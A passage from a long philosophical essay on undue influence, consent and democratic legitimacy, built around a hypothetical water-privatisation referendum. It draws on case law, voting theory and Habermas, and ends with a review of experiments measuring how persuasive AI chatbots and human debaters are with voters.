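Some relationships, such as those between parent and child, doctor and patient, and solicitor and client, satisfy the first requirement automatically, but marriage doesn't. The second requirement stops courts from treating ordinary gifts, such as Christmas presents, as suspect. *Etridge* concerned wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls thought that such a guarantee doesn't normally call for an explanation, because a couple's fortunes usually depend on each other. He also allowed husbands some exaggeration about their businesses' prospects.

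The Court of Appeal went further in *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), where it undid a gift that the giver had suggested himself. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies, depended on his neighbour Susan Osborn for shopping and meals. He offered her his savings several times, and at first she said nothing. Eventually he told her to cash in all his investments and keep the money, which came to £297,005, or nearly 92 per cent of his liquid assets. She never told him the total. The sale left him with about £27,000 in cash and the prospect of a tax bill of nearly £50,000. She lied about his finances after he died, but the trial judge found that she hadn't pressed him for the gift and that he had made it of his own free will. The Court of Appeal disagreed, largely because Pritler hadn't known the size or effect of the gift and nobody had advised him.

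*Hammond* is partly about missing information, but one of the judges quoted a textbook's view that the problem in such cases is "not lack of understanding but lack of independence". The usual way to rebut the presumption is therefore to prove that someone independent explained the transaction to the giver beforehand. The adviser doesn't have to approve of it, as Estates Gazette noted in its coverage of *Etridge*. Even so, advice isn't always enough, because someone can fully understand a gift and still be unable to refuse it.

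Lawyers disagree about whether the giver must also follow the advice. The trial judge in *Allcard* thought not, although he accepted that Miss Allcard would have dismissed any advice against the gift as a temptation of the devil. According to a leading textbook, independence will be hard to prove if the giver ignored the advice. Taken literally, that view would make advice almost useless as a defence, since people who follow advice not to give don't make the gift. Ridge suggests that advice should count for more when the recipient gained nothing personally and both sides acted in good faith on shared beliefs. When the recipient profited, the giver should at least have taken the advice seriously.

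The doctrine can also apply to a company when someone else does the persuading. A bank that accepts a wife's guarantee can lose it if she signed under her husband's undue influence and the bank failed to take the required precautions. In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* (2025), the UK Supreme Court applied this rule to a joint loan of £384,000, because the bank knew that £39,500 of it would pay off debts owed only by the woman's partner.

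### Why the doctrine doesn't reach a campaign

Suppose the campaigner had visited Elsie every week for eight months, done her accounts and become the only person she consulted about the farm, and Elsie had then given her well to the campaigner's employer. This would probably meet both requirements, and the manager would have to show that Elsie had decided independently. So influence without lies or threats can invalidate consent in law, and philosophers didn't recently invent the objection to it.

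A referendum campaign is different, mainly because it lacks this kind of relationship. The doctrine concerns influence between particular people, typically where one trusts the other to look after her affairs. Voters know that the campaigner works for the company that wants their water, and they can like her without relying on her for advice. A few voters might come to rely on her, especially if she visits them at home. In Ridge's account of the Australian case *Hartigan* (2002), a young mother gave her farm to the Hare Krishna movement, and the judge found that she had come to trust its two representatives during the negotiations. But a relationship with a few voters wouldn't invalidate everyone else's consent.

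The second requirement is harder to apply. Permanently giving away control of a country's water seems to call for an explanation, but a single Yes vote gives nothing away, and wanting the pipes mended is an ordinary motive for casting it. Voters also had access to outside advice, which Miss Allcard lacked. They could read the engineers' reports, and nobody had made them promise not to talk to outsiders. Even if a court presumed undue influence, that access would help rebut the presumption. A remedy would also be hard to find, because a court undoes a gift by returning property to the person who gave it, and the Yes voters never owned the water individually.

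The law of wills may be a better comparison, because people expect affection to influence a will. In *Hall v Hall* (1868), a wife had allegedly influenced her husband's will. The judge told the jury that a person making a will "may be led but not driven". According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, he counted appeals to affection, gratitude and pity as legitimate. But he thought that nagging could invalidate a will, even without force or threats, if the person gave in to get some peace. By that standard, the campaigner may use as much charm as she likes to lead voters. Anyone who challenges a will for undue influence must also prove it, because courts do not presume it. Ashfords' *A first look at the recommendations in the Law Commission report 2025* reports a proposal to let courts infer it from the evidence.

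### Whether manipulation always invalidates consent

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation undermines consent. Suppose a researcher needs volunteers for a painful study. She truthfully tells a former patient that the nurses who saved his life would be hurt if he refused. He feels guilty and signs. Many people would say that she shouldn't go ahead, even if he could have refused with some effort. Consent gives him control over what happens to his body, and she has interfered with that control to get what she wants. This is a good reason to hold that manipulation always invalidates consent, since such a rule would stop manipulators from benefiting from their methods.

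The view that all manipulation invalidates consent has trouble with the charming dinner guest who borrows a van. If his charm was manipulation, the view absurdly implies that he took the van without permission and his host could report it stolen. Faden, Beauchamp and King can avoid this result because they think manipulation comes in degrees. Their view would let the host's consent stand while allowing that more controlling charm could invalidate it. Anyone who defines manipulation broadly more or less has to accept some threshold below which it leaves consent valid. Otherwise, if wearing a suit to an interview is manipulation, many employers never validly agreed to hire their staff.

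Philosophers have had a similar dispute about deception. Tom Dougherty argues that if someone conceals a "dealbreaker" from a sexual partner (a fact that would have made the partner refuse), the partner's consent is invalid, whatever the fact concerns. *How not to think about deceptive sex* argues against him. Bromwich and Millum accept his verdict about sex but reject his explanation, which they think has very implausible implications. They say he conflates the requirements of disclosure and understanding.

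A similar test for manipulation would be whether the person would have refused without it. Elsie's consent would then be invalid, because she wouldn't have given her well to a duller visitor. But so would the host's consent to lend her van, because she wouldn't have lent it to a duller guest either. The test works less well for charm than for concealed facts, because Elsie knows exactly what she is giving away and who will get it, while someone deceived about a dealbreaker doesn't know an important fact about what she is agreeing to.

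A threshold could also depend on what is at stake. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls said that the greater the disadvantage to a vulnerable person, the more convincing the explanation must be. Charm that wouldn't invalidate the loan of a van might then invalidate the permanent gift of a well. Even if a bigger loss doesn't make a decision less free, it can be evidence that the decision wasn't free, because people seldom give nearly everything they own to someone they merely like. There is also more reason to be careful when a mistake would be permanent.

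### Agreeing to be persuaded

People sometimes consent to persuasion itself. Someone who joins a debate agrees to let opponents try to change her mind, and she can't complain if they succeed by being funnier than she is. But that agreement doesn't allow them to lie to her or call her at midnight.

Other requests permit more. Nadia wants to give up smoking and asks her brother to stop her by any honest means, including guilt. If he mentions her children whenever she reaches for a cigarette, he is guilt-tripping her, but she has no grounds for complaint. Informed consent can remove the disrespect that Marshall finds in political persuasion, and it seems to do the same here. But her permission doesn't cover a guilt trip about her choice of husband. She can also withdraw her permission, though it may be hard to tell when she has. She asked for help because she expected her resolve to fail, so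 her brother might reasonably ignore "leave me alone" on a bad evening, but he should take it seriously if she says it calmly a week later.

A person can agree to be persuaded without agreeing to whatever she is persuaded to do, as when she invites a salesman in without committing to buy a vacuum cleaner. This distinction hardly matters for Nadia, who chose the goal herself, but it mattered in *Allcard*. Miss Allcard had willingly joined the sisterhood and approved of its rules, so in a sense she had agreed to live under Miss Skinner's influence. The court still asked whether she was free when she made the gifts. Her earlier vow had no legal force, and a commentator in The Spectator in July 1887 took the principle to be that a person must be free when she acts, whatever she resolved before. Similarly, a voter who goes to a rally has agreed to let the campaigner try to persuade him. His attendance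 gives the manager no right to his water, so the argument still depends on whether his vote was valid consent.

### Invalid consent, harm and wrongs

Consent can be invalid even if nobody behaved badly. In *Allcard*, Lord Justice Cotton said the court steps in on grounds of public policy, not because the recipient has necessarily done anything wrongful. But judges and scholars disagree about this. Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence implies that someone has misused their influence. Some scholars base the doctrine on the giver's impaired will, while Ridge bases it on the recipient's unconscionable conduct. She thinks Miss Skinner, though her character was beyond reproach, acted unconscionably in the legal sense by accepting the gifts. On either view, the campaigner couldn't defend a gift from Elsie simply by proving that her own intentions were good.

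Valid consent can also lead to disaster. A patient who understands the risks of an operation may die from one of them without anyone having wronged him. The Spectator's *Enthusiasm and its responsibilities* quotes Lord Justice Lindley's statement in *Allcard* that the doctrine of undue influence exists to save people from "being victimised by other people", and not from their own folly. If Elsie discusses the gift with a good solicitor, thinks about it for a month and still signs, a court will probably uphold it, even if she later loses the farm.

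The fifth step wrongly infers from Elsie's valid consent that nobody wronged her. A man who talks his friend, a recovering gambler, into one more night at the casino, knowing what usually happens, has treated his friend badly, even if every bet is valid and the casino may keep the money. Similarly, the manager may own Elsie's well, but she has a fair complaint against the campaigner, who befriended her and then used the friendship to talk her into something the campaigner expected to ruin her.

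A defender can reply with the old legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, that no wrong is done to someone who is willing. The maxim is plausible for whatever the person was willing to accept. Elsie was willing to give up the well, so she can't accuse the manager of theft. That doesn't mean she was willing to let a friend be paid to steer her towards ruin.

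## Majority decisions and unequal power to persuade

Elsie could give away only her own well, but the Yes voters gave away everybody's water, including that of the 46 per cent who voted No and of children too young to vote. Even if every Yes vote was valid consent, the manager's right to set prices for people who refused or had no say needs another justification.

### Why a vote is not a sum of consents

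If ten people each lend a neighbour £10 and he tricked one of them, he has to return that person's £10 but can keep the rest. A vote can't be divided this way, because each voter has a tiny share in one decision that binds everyone. If the vote is about an aquifer, for example, no voter can take back her own part of it.

Suppose Yes won by 54 to 46, but a tenth of the Yes voters (5.4 of every 100 people who voted) were so much under the campaigner's influence that their consent was invalid. Yes still wins by 48.6 to 46 if we strike out their votes, but loses by 48.6 to 51.4 if we assume that they would have voted No without her. We can't use the idea of valid consent to choose between these corrections, and because the ballot was secret, nobody could identify those voters anyway.

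A persuader may also need to change very few minds. If a country is against a proposal by 52 to 48, she can produce a tie by winning over one in 26 opponents. With one more vote the proposal passes, and it binds the other 25 even if they listened to her and rejected everything she said. Elsie could have kept her well by resisting the campaigner, but a voter who resists can still lose his water if enough others are persuaded.

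John Locke thought that people who are outvoted have still consented to the result, because anyone who joins a political society agrees "to submit to the determination of the majority". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) reports the objection, from David Hume and others, that almost all states began in violence rather than agreement. Some of Locke's defenders reply that people consent tacitly by living in a country. But someone who agrees to let majorities govern her hasn't obviously agreed to let one majority give control of her water supply to a company that no later majority can remove.

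Jean-Jacques Rousseau made the bolder claim that in a properly conducted vote, citizens give their opinions about the common good, and those who lose discover that they were mistaken. On this view, an engineer who voted No would have to conclude from the count that the aquifer was safe. That would make sense only if the majority were a better judge of aquifers than she was.

### Fair procedures and equal votes

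The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean people's belief in an authority, and he counted faith in a leader's charisma as one of its sources. The water decision may have been legitimate in that sense. But the fifth step of the argument requires a reason why people ought to respect the result, not only evidence that they do.

*Pure proceduralists* hold that a democratic decision is legitimate if a fair process produced it, however it turns out. They argue that people disagree so deeply about what a good outcome is that all they can share is a fair way of settling the disagreement. The referendum seems to meet this standard, since everyone had one vote and the count was honest. The collapse of the aquifer shows that the voters chose badly, but on this view their decision can still be legitimate.

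David Estlund objects that tossing a coin is fair too. A coin would have given Yes and No equal chances, but few people would accept it as a way to decide who controls a country's water. Proceduralists reply that voting is fair in a way a coin toss is not. Thomas Christiano argues that only democracy publicly treats people as equals, while Daniel Viehoff and Niko Kolodny argue that only democracy avoids making some citizens subordinate to the decisions of others. But the argument about subordination makes the referendum harder to defend. If equal votes matter because they prevent subordination, it is odd to use them to put everyone permanently under one company's control.

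Equal votes also give limited protection against a skilled persuader. In Alonso and Câmara's model, rational voters can end up worse off on average than if the politician had told them nothing. Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, holds that the process must be epistemically fair as well as politically fair. Epistemic fairness concerns how people put forward and test claims to knowledge. The referendum does worse on this test. The engineers could publish their warning, but the campaigner never had to answer it, so the public never learned whether the manager had a good reply.

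### The force of the better argument

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that a legitimate decision must come from open discussion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he wanted discussion to exclude every persuasive force except the "unforced force of the better argument". In such a discussion, anyone who can speak and act may take part, make or question any claim, and express attitudes, desires and needs. Nobody may use coercion to stop them. Speakers must be sincere, and must justify what they say when asked or explain why they won't.

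The campaigner keeps most of these rules. She is sincere, answers questions and silences nobody. But her charm persuades people without being an argument. She also seems to engage in what Habermas calls *strategic action* rather than *communicative action*. In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding and are willing to revise their own aims if they hear better reasons. In strategic action, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* explains, a speaker arrives with a fixed objective and tries to get others to comply with it. The campaigner was acting strategically if she would have given the same speech in the next town even after an engineer at a public meeting had convinced her that the aquifer would run dry.

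Hardly any campaigner would pass this test, but Habermas's theory of law applies to the process as a whole. His *principle of democracy* is that laws are legitimate only if they "can meet with the assent of all citizens" in a legally constituted process of discussion and lawmaking. He allows for fair compromises as well as moral arguments in that process. A one-sided speaker might not damage it if somebody else had to deal with what she left out. For example, a parliamentary committee might have made the manager's own engineers give evidence. In the referendum as described, nobody on the Yes side did that job.

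Habermas knew that public debate often falls short. In *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), he traced rational criticism of government to the coffee houses, salons and newspapers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, though nearly all the participants were educated men with property. By the middle of the twentieth century, he thought, states, companies and interest groups could use public relations to get the public to applaud decisions they had already made, which is roughly what Bernays offered his clients.

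The theory may condemn too many decisions. It is hard to think of a law that could win the assent of all citizens, and the American political scientist William Riker thought the "common good" that laws are supposed to serve was an illusion. Habermas's rules show what was wrong with the water campaign, but if every referendum falls short of the ideal, a defender of the vote can fairly object that the rules don't set a threshold for how far short is too far.

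### Reliable majorities

Others defend majorities because they expect them to be right. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about votes between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of choosing correctly, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters are *independent*, meaning that knowing whether one of them is right doesn't help predict whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the number of voters grows. Similarly, a coin slightly biased towards heads can easily land tails once, but it is very unlikely to land tails in most of a million tosses.

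Suppose 1,001 people vote on whether the aquifer would survive the manager's plan, and each has a 0.52 chance of being right. On average about 521 of them will be right, which is 20 more than the 501 needed for a majority. The number who are right varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 16, so the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time.

If some common influence, such as eight months of speeches about pipes, lowers each voter's chance of being right to 0.47, about 470 voters will be right on average. The majority will then be right only about 3 per cent of the time.

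| Number of voters | Correct majority if each is right with probability 0.52 | Correct majority if each is right with probability 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 66% | 27% |
| 1,001 | 90% | 3% |
| 10,001 | Over 99.9% | Almost never |

A drop of five percentage points in each voter's chance of judging correctly can turn a reliable electorate into an unreliable one, and adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

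These figures assume that voters are independent once we know the campaign's effect on them. But nobody knows in advance whether a campaign will inform voters or mislead them. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that it leaves each voter with a 0.52 chance of being right, and a 30 per cent chance that it leaves each with 0.47. Each voter's overall chance of being right is then 0.505. A million independent voters at 0.505 would almost certainly produce a correct majority. These million will do so only about 70 per cent of the time, because the campaign helps or misleads all of them together. If one voter was wrong, we therefore have some reason to suspect that the others were too.

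The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that secret ballots stop votes from influencing each other but leave their common causes in place, including shared evidence, shared ways of thinking and even a hot day. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that probably every courtroom has such a common cause, because the jurors all observe the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors won't help the majority reach the right verdict.

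In an older model, each voter copies an *opinion leader* with some probability. Suppose voters who judge for themselves are right 52 per cent of the time. If more than one voter in 26 copies a leader who is wrong, fewer than half of a very large electorate will be right. If the leader is right, the majority will be right too, so a million voters become exactly as reliable as one leader. The same one in 26 produced a tie earlier, because copying a mistaken leader takes two votes in every 100 from the correct side's 52. If about one voter in ten copied a mistaken leader, each voter's chance of being right would fall to 0.47.

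If a thousand neighbours discuss the plan with one another, some will be too pessimistic about the aquifer and others too optimistic, and many of their mistakes will cancel out. If one campaigner has a thousand similar conversations, her mistakes will push all her listeners in the same direction, even if she is as honest and friendly as the neighbours are. Discussion among the neighbours also has a drawback, since people who pool their information may judge better individually but also become more alike. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four kinds of independence and argue that the one that applies depends on how people interact and what evidence they share.

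If majorities are legitimate because they are reliable, the referendum's legitimacy is in doubt, even though the campaigner told no lies. But the theorem applies only if there is a correct answer and the voters are all trying to find it. There is a correct answer to whether the aquifer will last, but there may not be one to whether cheaper repairs are worth a risk to it. A man who votes for whatever suits his own street isn't trying to answer either question.

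A deeper objection is that if reliability is what counts, people who know more than the voters seem to have a better claim to rule. Cristina Lafont argues that theories of this kind would require citizens to defer once someone had identified the correct decision. The engineers were right about the aquifer, but most people wouldn't conclude that the engineers should have decided alone. In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy* (2023), Peter takes a middle position, on which legitimacy depends both on respecting citizens' will and on how decision-making responds to the evidence. The referendum respected the will of the majority, but it is doubtful that it responded to the evidence, because the debate was mostly about something else even though the engineers' reports were available throughout.

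### One persuader and millions of voters

The campaigner has one vote, like everyone else, but in the eight months before polling day she may have more influence on the result than any hundred thousand other citizens. Someone who cares about political equality can object to that even if the campaigner never treated any listener badly.

A similar argument is familiar from debates about campaign money. People who want to limit political spending usually argue that donors can buy favours from politicians, or that the rich get a louder voice than the poor. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court accepted the danger of corruption as a reason to limit donations to candidates, but rejected equality as a reason to limit what people spend on political speech. Corruption has little to do with the water campaign, since the campaigner bribed nobody, but the worry about equality fits it well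 because the manager had far more to spend than the engineers.

But if she had been an unpaid volunteer, her warmth, stamina and memory for names would have given her much the same power, and hardly anyone who wants to cap advertising wants to limit the use of these qualities. A defender of the campaign can add that fame and good arguments are also unequally distributed. A well-known singer reaches more voters than a plumber. A scientist who finds a decisive argument may change more votes than both of them, and nobody thinks she should keep it to herself for the sake of equality.

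This is a good reply to anyone who demands equal influence. It is less convincing against someone who asks only that people have a fair chance to be heard, because the engineers could have had a much better chance if somebody had paid for it. It also groups very different advantages together. Once the scientist has published her argument, the plumber can repeat it, check it and use any flaw he finds against her, but he can't borrow the campaigner's charm. Charm and fame, like money, help whichever side has them, right or wrong. They have usually been less dangerous than money because one speaker can visit only one town in an evening, a limit that would not apply to a persuader who could talk to everyone at once.

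Philip Pettit's theory of freedom as *non-domination* offers another way to state the objection. One person dominates another if he has power over her that she can't control, even if he never uses it. A kind master, for example, still dominates his slave. Pettit defends democracy as the only system that can secure freedom from domination, by giving citizens equal control over their government.

The campaigner may not dominate the people she talks to, since any of them can ask a hard question, walk away or vote No. But they control only their own responses. A farmer who has never met her can't stop her from winning over the few voters who will decide what happens to his water. Her power over him comes from persuading those voters, so it doesn't depend on any conversation in which he could object.

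The obvious answer is that she doesn't control those other people. They make up their own minds, and the farmer's fate always depends on what other voters decide. The strength of this answer depends on how reliably she can persuade them. If her efforts sometimes work and sometimes backfire, she is only contributing to a decision that the voters make. If she could choose almost any proposal and be sure of winning over one in 26 of its opponents, she would effectively choose the result in a closely divided country, even though each voter decided freely.

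Pettit's theory gives a clearer objection to what the voters chose. The manager can raise prices or cut off a district, and no citizen can stop it, so it dominates citizens even if its prices are fair. But Pettit separates whether the state imposes a just social order from whether it imposes that order in an appropriate way. He could therefore call the transfer unjust without having to call the vote illegitimate.

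Bagg and Tranvik, in *An Adversarial Ethics of Campaigns and Elections*, expect less of elections than this discussion has. They doubt that elections reflect a coherent popular will, and value them mainly because competition between parties makes it harder for one faction to capture the state. On that view, a brilliant persuader is less worrying if her opponents can find one of their own. But Bagg and Tranvik also warn of arms races, in which a tactic gives such an advantage that scrupulous competitors must adopt it or lose, as happened with doping in cycling. If the No side had hired an equally charming speaker, voters might still have heard very little about the aquifer.

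### Changing the question

The chairman who got his aviation club to lease the planes he wanted didn't have to persuade anyone. Riker called this way of winning *heresthetics* and described it as "structuring the world so you can win". Noggle distinguishes two versions. In one, someone changes the situation so that other people have reason to decide differently. For example, opponents of the water plan might add a clause that doubled the pay of every member of parliament, so that the plan's supporters would vote it down. In the other, someone changes the rules so that the result is different even though nobody decides differently, as when a party redraws electoral districts.

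The order of votes, which the chairman used, can have the same effect. Suppose the country has three choices. It could keep its water public, lease it to the manager for ten years, or transfer it for good. Three equal groups of voters rank them like this:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who distrust the manager | Public | Lease | Transfer |
| People who want private management but would like a way out | Lease | Transfer | Public |
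| People who think a tenant would neglect the pipes | Transfer | Public | Lease |

Two-thirds of voters prefer public control to a lease, two-thirds prefer a lease to a transfer, and two-thirds prefer a transfer to public control. Each option loses to one of the others, so whoever sets the order of votes can choose the winner by introducing it last, without lies or secrecy. If the country first votes between public control and a lease, public control wins and then loses to the transfer. If it first votes between public control and the transfer, the transfer wins and then loses to the lease.

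Voters who see how the order of the votes affects the result can respond by voting strategically. In the order that leads to a transfer, people who distrust the manager could vote for the lease in the first round, even though they prefer public control. The lease would then win both rounds, and they would avoid the transfer, the result they like least. But to do this, they need to know how everyone else will vote.

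A referendum with only two options can hide this. If the ballot offers a transfer or public control, these voters approve the transfer by two to one, even though just as large a majority would have preferred a lease to the transfer. The person who wrote the question may then have had more influence than the campaigner. Each of these votes treats people equally, so a proceduralist who looks only at the count can't say which result is legitimate. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method can avoid this kind of problem while also meeting a few other reasonable conditions. A critic can still object to one person controlling the agenda.

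An honest campaigner can also win by changing what an election is about. Voters who disagreed about private companies all agreed that the pipes leaked. By talking about the pipes, the campaigner may have won votes without changing anyone's view of who should control the water. This tactic is somewhere between persuasion and heresthetics, and it is harder to regulate than a ballot paper because every campaign has to decide what to talk about.

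### People who had no vote

A girl born in one of the poorest districts in the year of the referendum is twelve when the aquifer collapses. She didn't vote and never heard the campaigner. The maxim that no wrong is done to the willing doesn't apply to her or to people born later, because nobody asked whether they were willing.

Lack of consent can't be the whole objection, because children don't consent to any law, including the laws that send them to school. Adults usually have to decide for them. Ordinary laws are tolerable partly because parents have some reason to consider their children's interests, and partly because the children can vote to change the laws when they grow up, a chance the girl will never have with the water.

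Some theories of legitimacy do consider people like her. Under Habermas's more general principle, which covers morality as well as law, a rule is valid only if "all possibly affected persons" could agree to it in rational discussion. That seems to include children and people not yet born, although somebody else has to guess what they would say. Jeremy Bentham judged laws by whether they add to citizens' happiness, and by that standard the transfer fails badly. John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron object that such a theory offers no justification to those who lose when total happiness rises. Allen Buchanan instead argues that a political authority must, at minimum, protect basic human rights. If access to water is one of them, a majority can't legitimately put it at serious risk, however fairly it votes.

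None of these theories implies that every disastrous vote is a wrong. If the engineers had found the plan safe and an earthquake had then drained the aquifer, the girl would have been terribly unlucky. But the engineers published their warnings before the vote. If the campaigner believed them, she spent eight months helping to cause severe harm to people who had no chance to refuse it. The girl can complain about that even if every Yes voter knew the facts, enjoyed the campaign and gave valid consent. She may have the same complaint against Yes voters who believed the warnings. The girl has no water in summer either way, but her complaint against the campaigner is much weaker if the campaigner had good reason to think the engineers were mistaken.

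## Experiments on persuasion by argument and conversation

How campaigners try to persuade people would matter much less if they could hardly change anyone's mind. The mathematical models support the second step of the argument only in theory, but experiments can measure how far a conversation moves real people. Researchers randomly assign some participants to have the conversation and the rest to have none, or one about something else. They then ask everyone how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the average is 60 in the first group and 52 in the second, the effect is 8 percentage points.

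### Conversations on the doorstep

*Deep canvassing*, which Marshall finds manipulative, is a door-to-door method built on listening and swapping personal stories. Broockman and Kalla tested it in a Florida trial with 501 voters, published in 2016. Canvassers talked to some voters for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people and to others about recycling. The first group became less prejudiced, and the difference was still there three months later.

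In 2020 Kalla and Broockman published three more experiments, covering nearly 7,000 voters. One compared conversations that used only arguments for the inclusion of unauthorised immigrants with conversations in which people also exchanged stories. The arguments alone had no effect, but the conversations with stories had a small effect that lasted at least four months. These results suggested that a persuader should listen and tell stories instead of reciting facts, but experiments with AI systems have mostly suggested the opposite.

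### Chatbots and voters

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment held before the 2024 American presidential election, in which 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. It also reports similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around those countries' 2025 elections. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

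In the United States, people who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked to the pro-Harris one. The gap between chatbots supporting opposing candidates was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. If the two chatbots in each country were equally persuasive, each moved people by half the gap. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, writes that the Canadian and Polish chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, but the figures of about 10 in Lin and colleagues' tables for candidate preference are gaps between the two chatbots. Waldron also reports that, of the American chatbots that talked about policy, the pro-Harris one moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him.

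People's voting intentions changed too. After talking to the chatbot that supported Mark Carney, the share of Canadian participants who said they would vote for him rose by 5.0 percentage points. In the United States, the increases were about 2 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the effect on attitudes remained a month later.

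Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs. The chatbot raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points compared with a control group, and reduced it among strong supporters by 5.6. Only 99 strong opponents took part, so the true effect on them could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Still, people may be easier to persuade about an unfamiliar proposal than about a famous candidate, which would make the water referendum a better target than a presidential election.

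A much larger British study supports the idea that chatbots can move opinion on policy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had a 41 per cent larger effect than reading a 200-word message it had written. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

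A campaign may not need the largest model to get these effects. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be 1.6 points more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The researchers also had a small, freely available model generate at least twelve replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the older version of GPT-4o.

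### AI systems against expert persuaders

Until recently, AI systems and people seemed about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled the earlier studies that compared them directly and found a negligible average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. The margin of error ran from 0.05 in favour of people to 0.09 in favour of AI.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tried to give people a better chance against AI. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the ten British policy questions that all the persuaders would argue about. The debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Other persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with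 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. All of them typed messages to strangers, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
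| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance.

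When the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Before that, it had written 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters had written about 54 words and taken 95 seconds. This may partly explain the earlier studies, because an AI has less of an advantage when researchers compare single written messages of similar length. A well-organised human campaign might also do better than the debaters did, because it could paste in prepared answers. The debaters couldn't, because Hackenburg and colleagues had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text.

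The AI was also better than human canvassers at persuading people to donate small sums. In a separate experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

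Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants in the political experiments for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on those opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one.

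The fading would matter little in an irreversible vote such as the water referendum, because the effect would only need to last until polling day. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it immediately after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. These shares are far above the one in 26 opponents that the campaigner would need to persuade in a closely divided country, although people who support a policy in a survey may not vote for it.

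### Facts, stories and personalization

The strongest evidence that facts matter comes from experiments in which Lin and colleagues told some chatbots not to use them. With this instruction, the gap between the opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. They randomly assigned participants to chatbots with or without the instruction, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the result.

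In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models different instructions about how to persuade. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told just to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to use deep canvassing did worse than those with the simple instruction. This isn't a fair test of what Broockman and Kalla's canvassers do, because an AI has no personal experiences to share and would have to invent them. But human persuaders in the 2026 study who relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts were no more persuasive than the others.

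The number of claims may matter more than their quality. In the 2026 study, the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. They suggest that each extra claim might add a little to the case, that a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener, or that people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

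Whether this is rational persuasion depends on the explanation. A voter who hears twenty claims about the pipes and finds that one answers her main worry is responding to a reason. If she is instead impressed that anyone could produce twenty claims, she may not have weighed any of them. Her reaction has some basis, since good cases often have more evidence behind them, but an AI can produce a long list of claims for almost any case.

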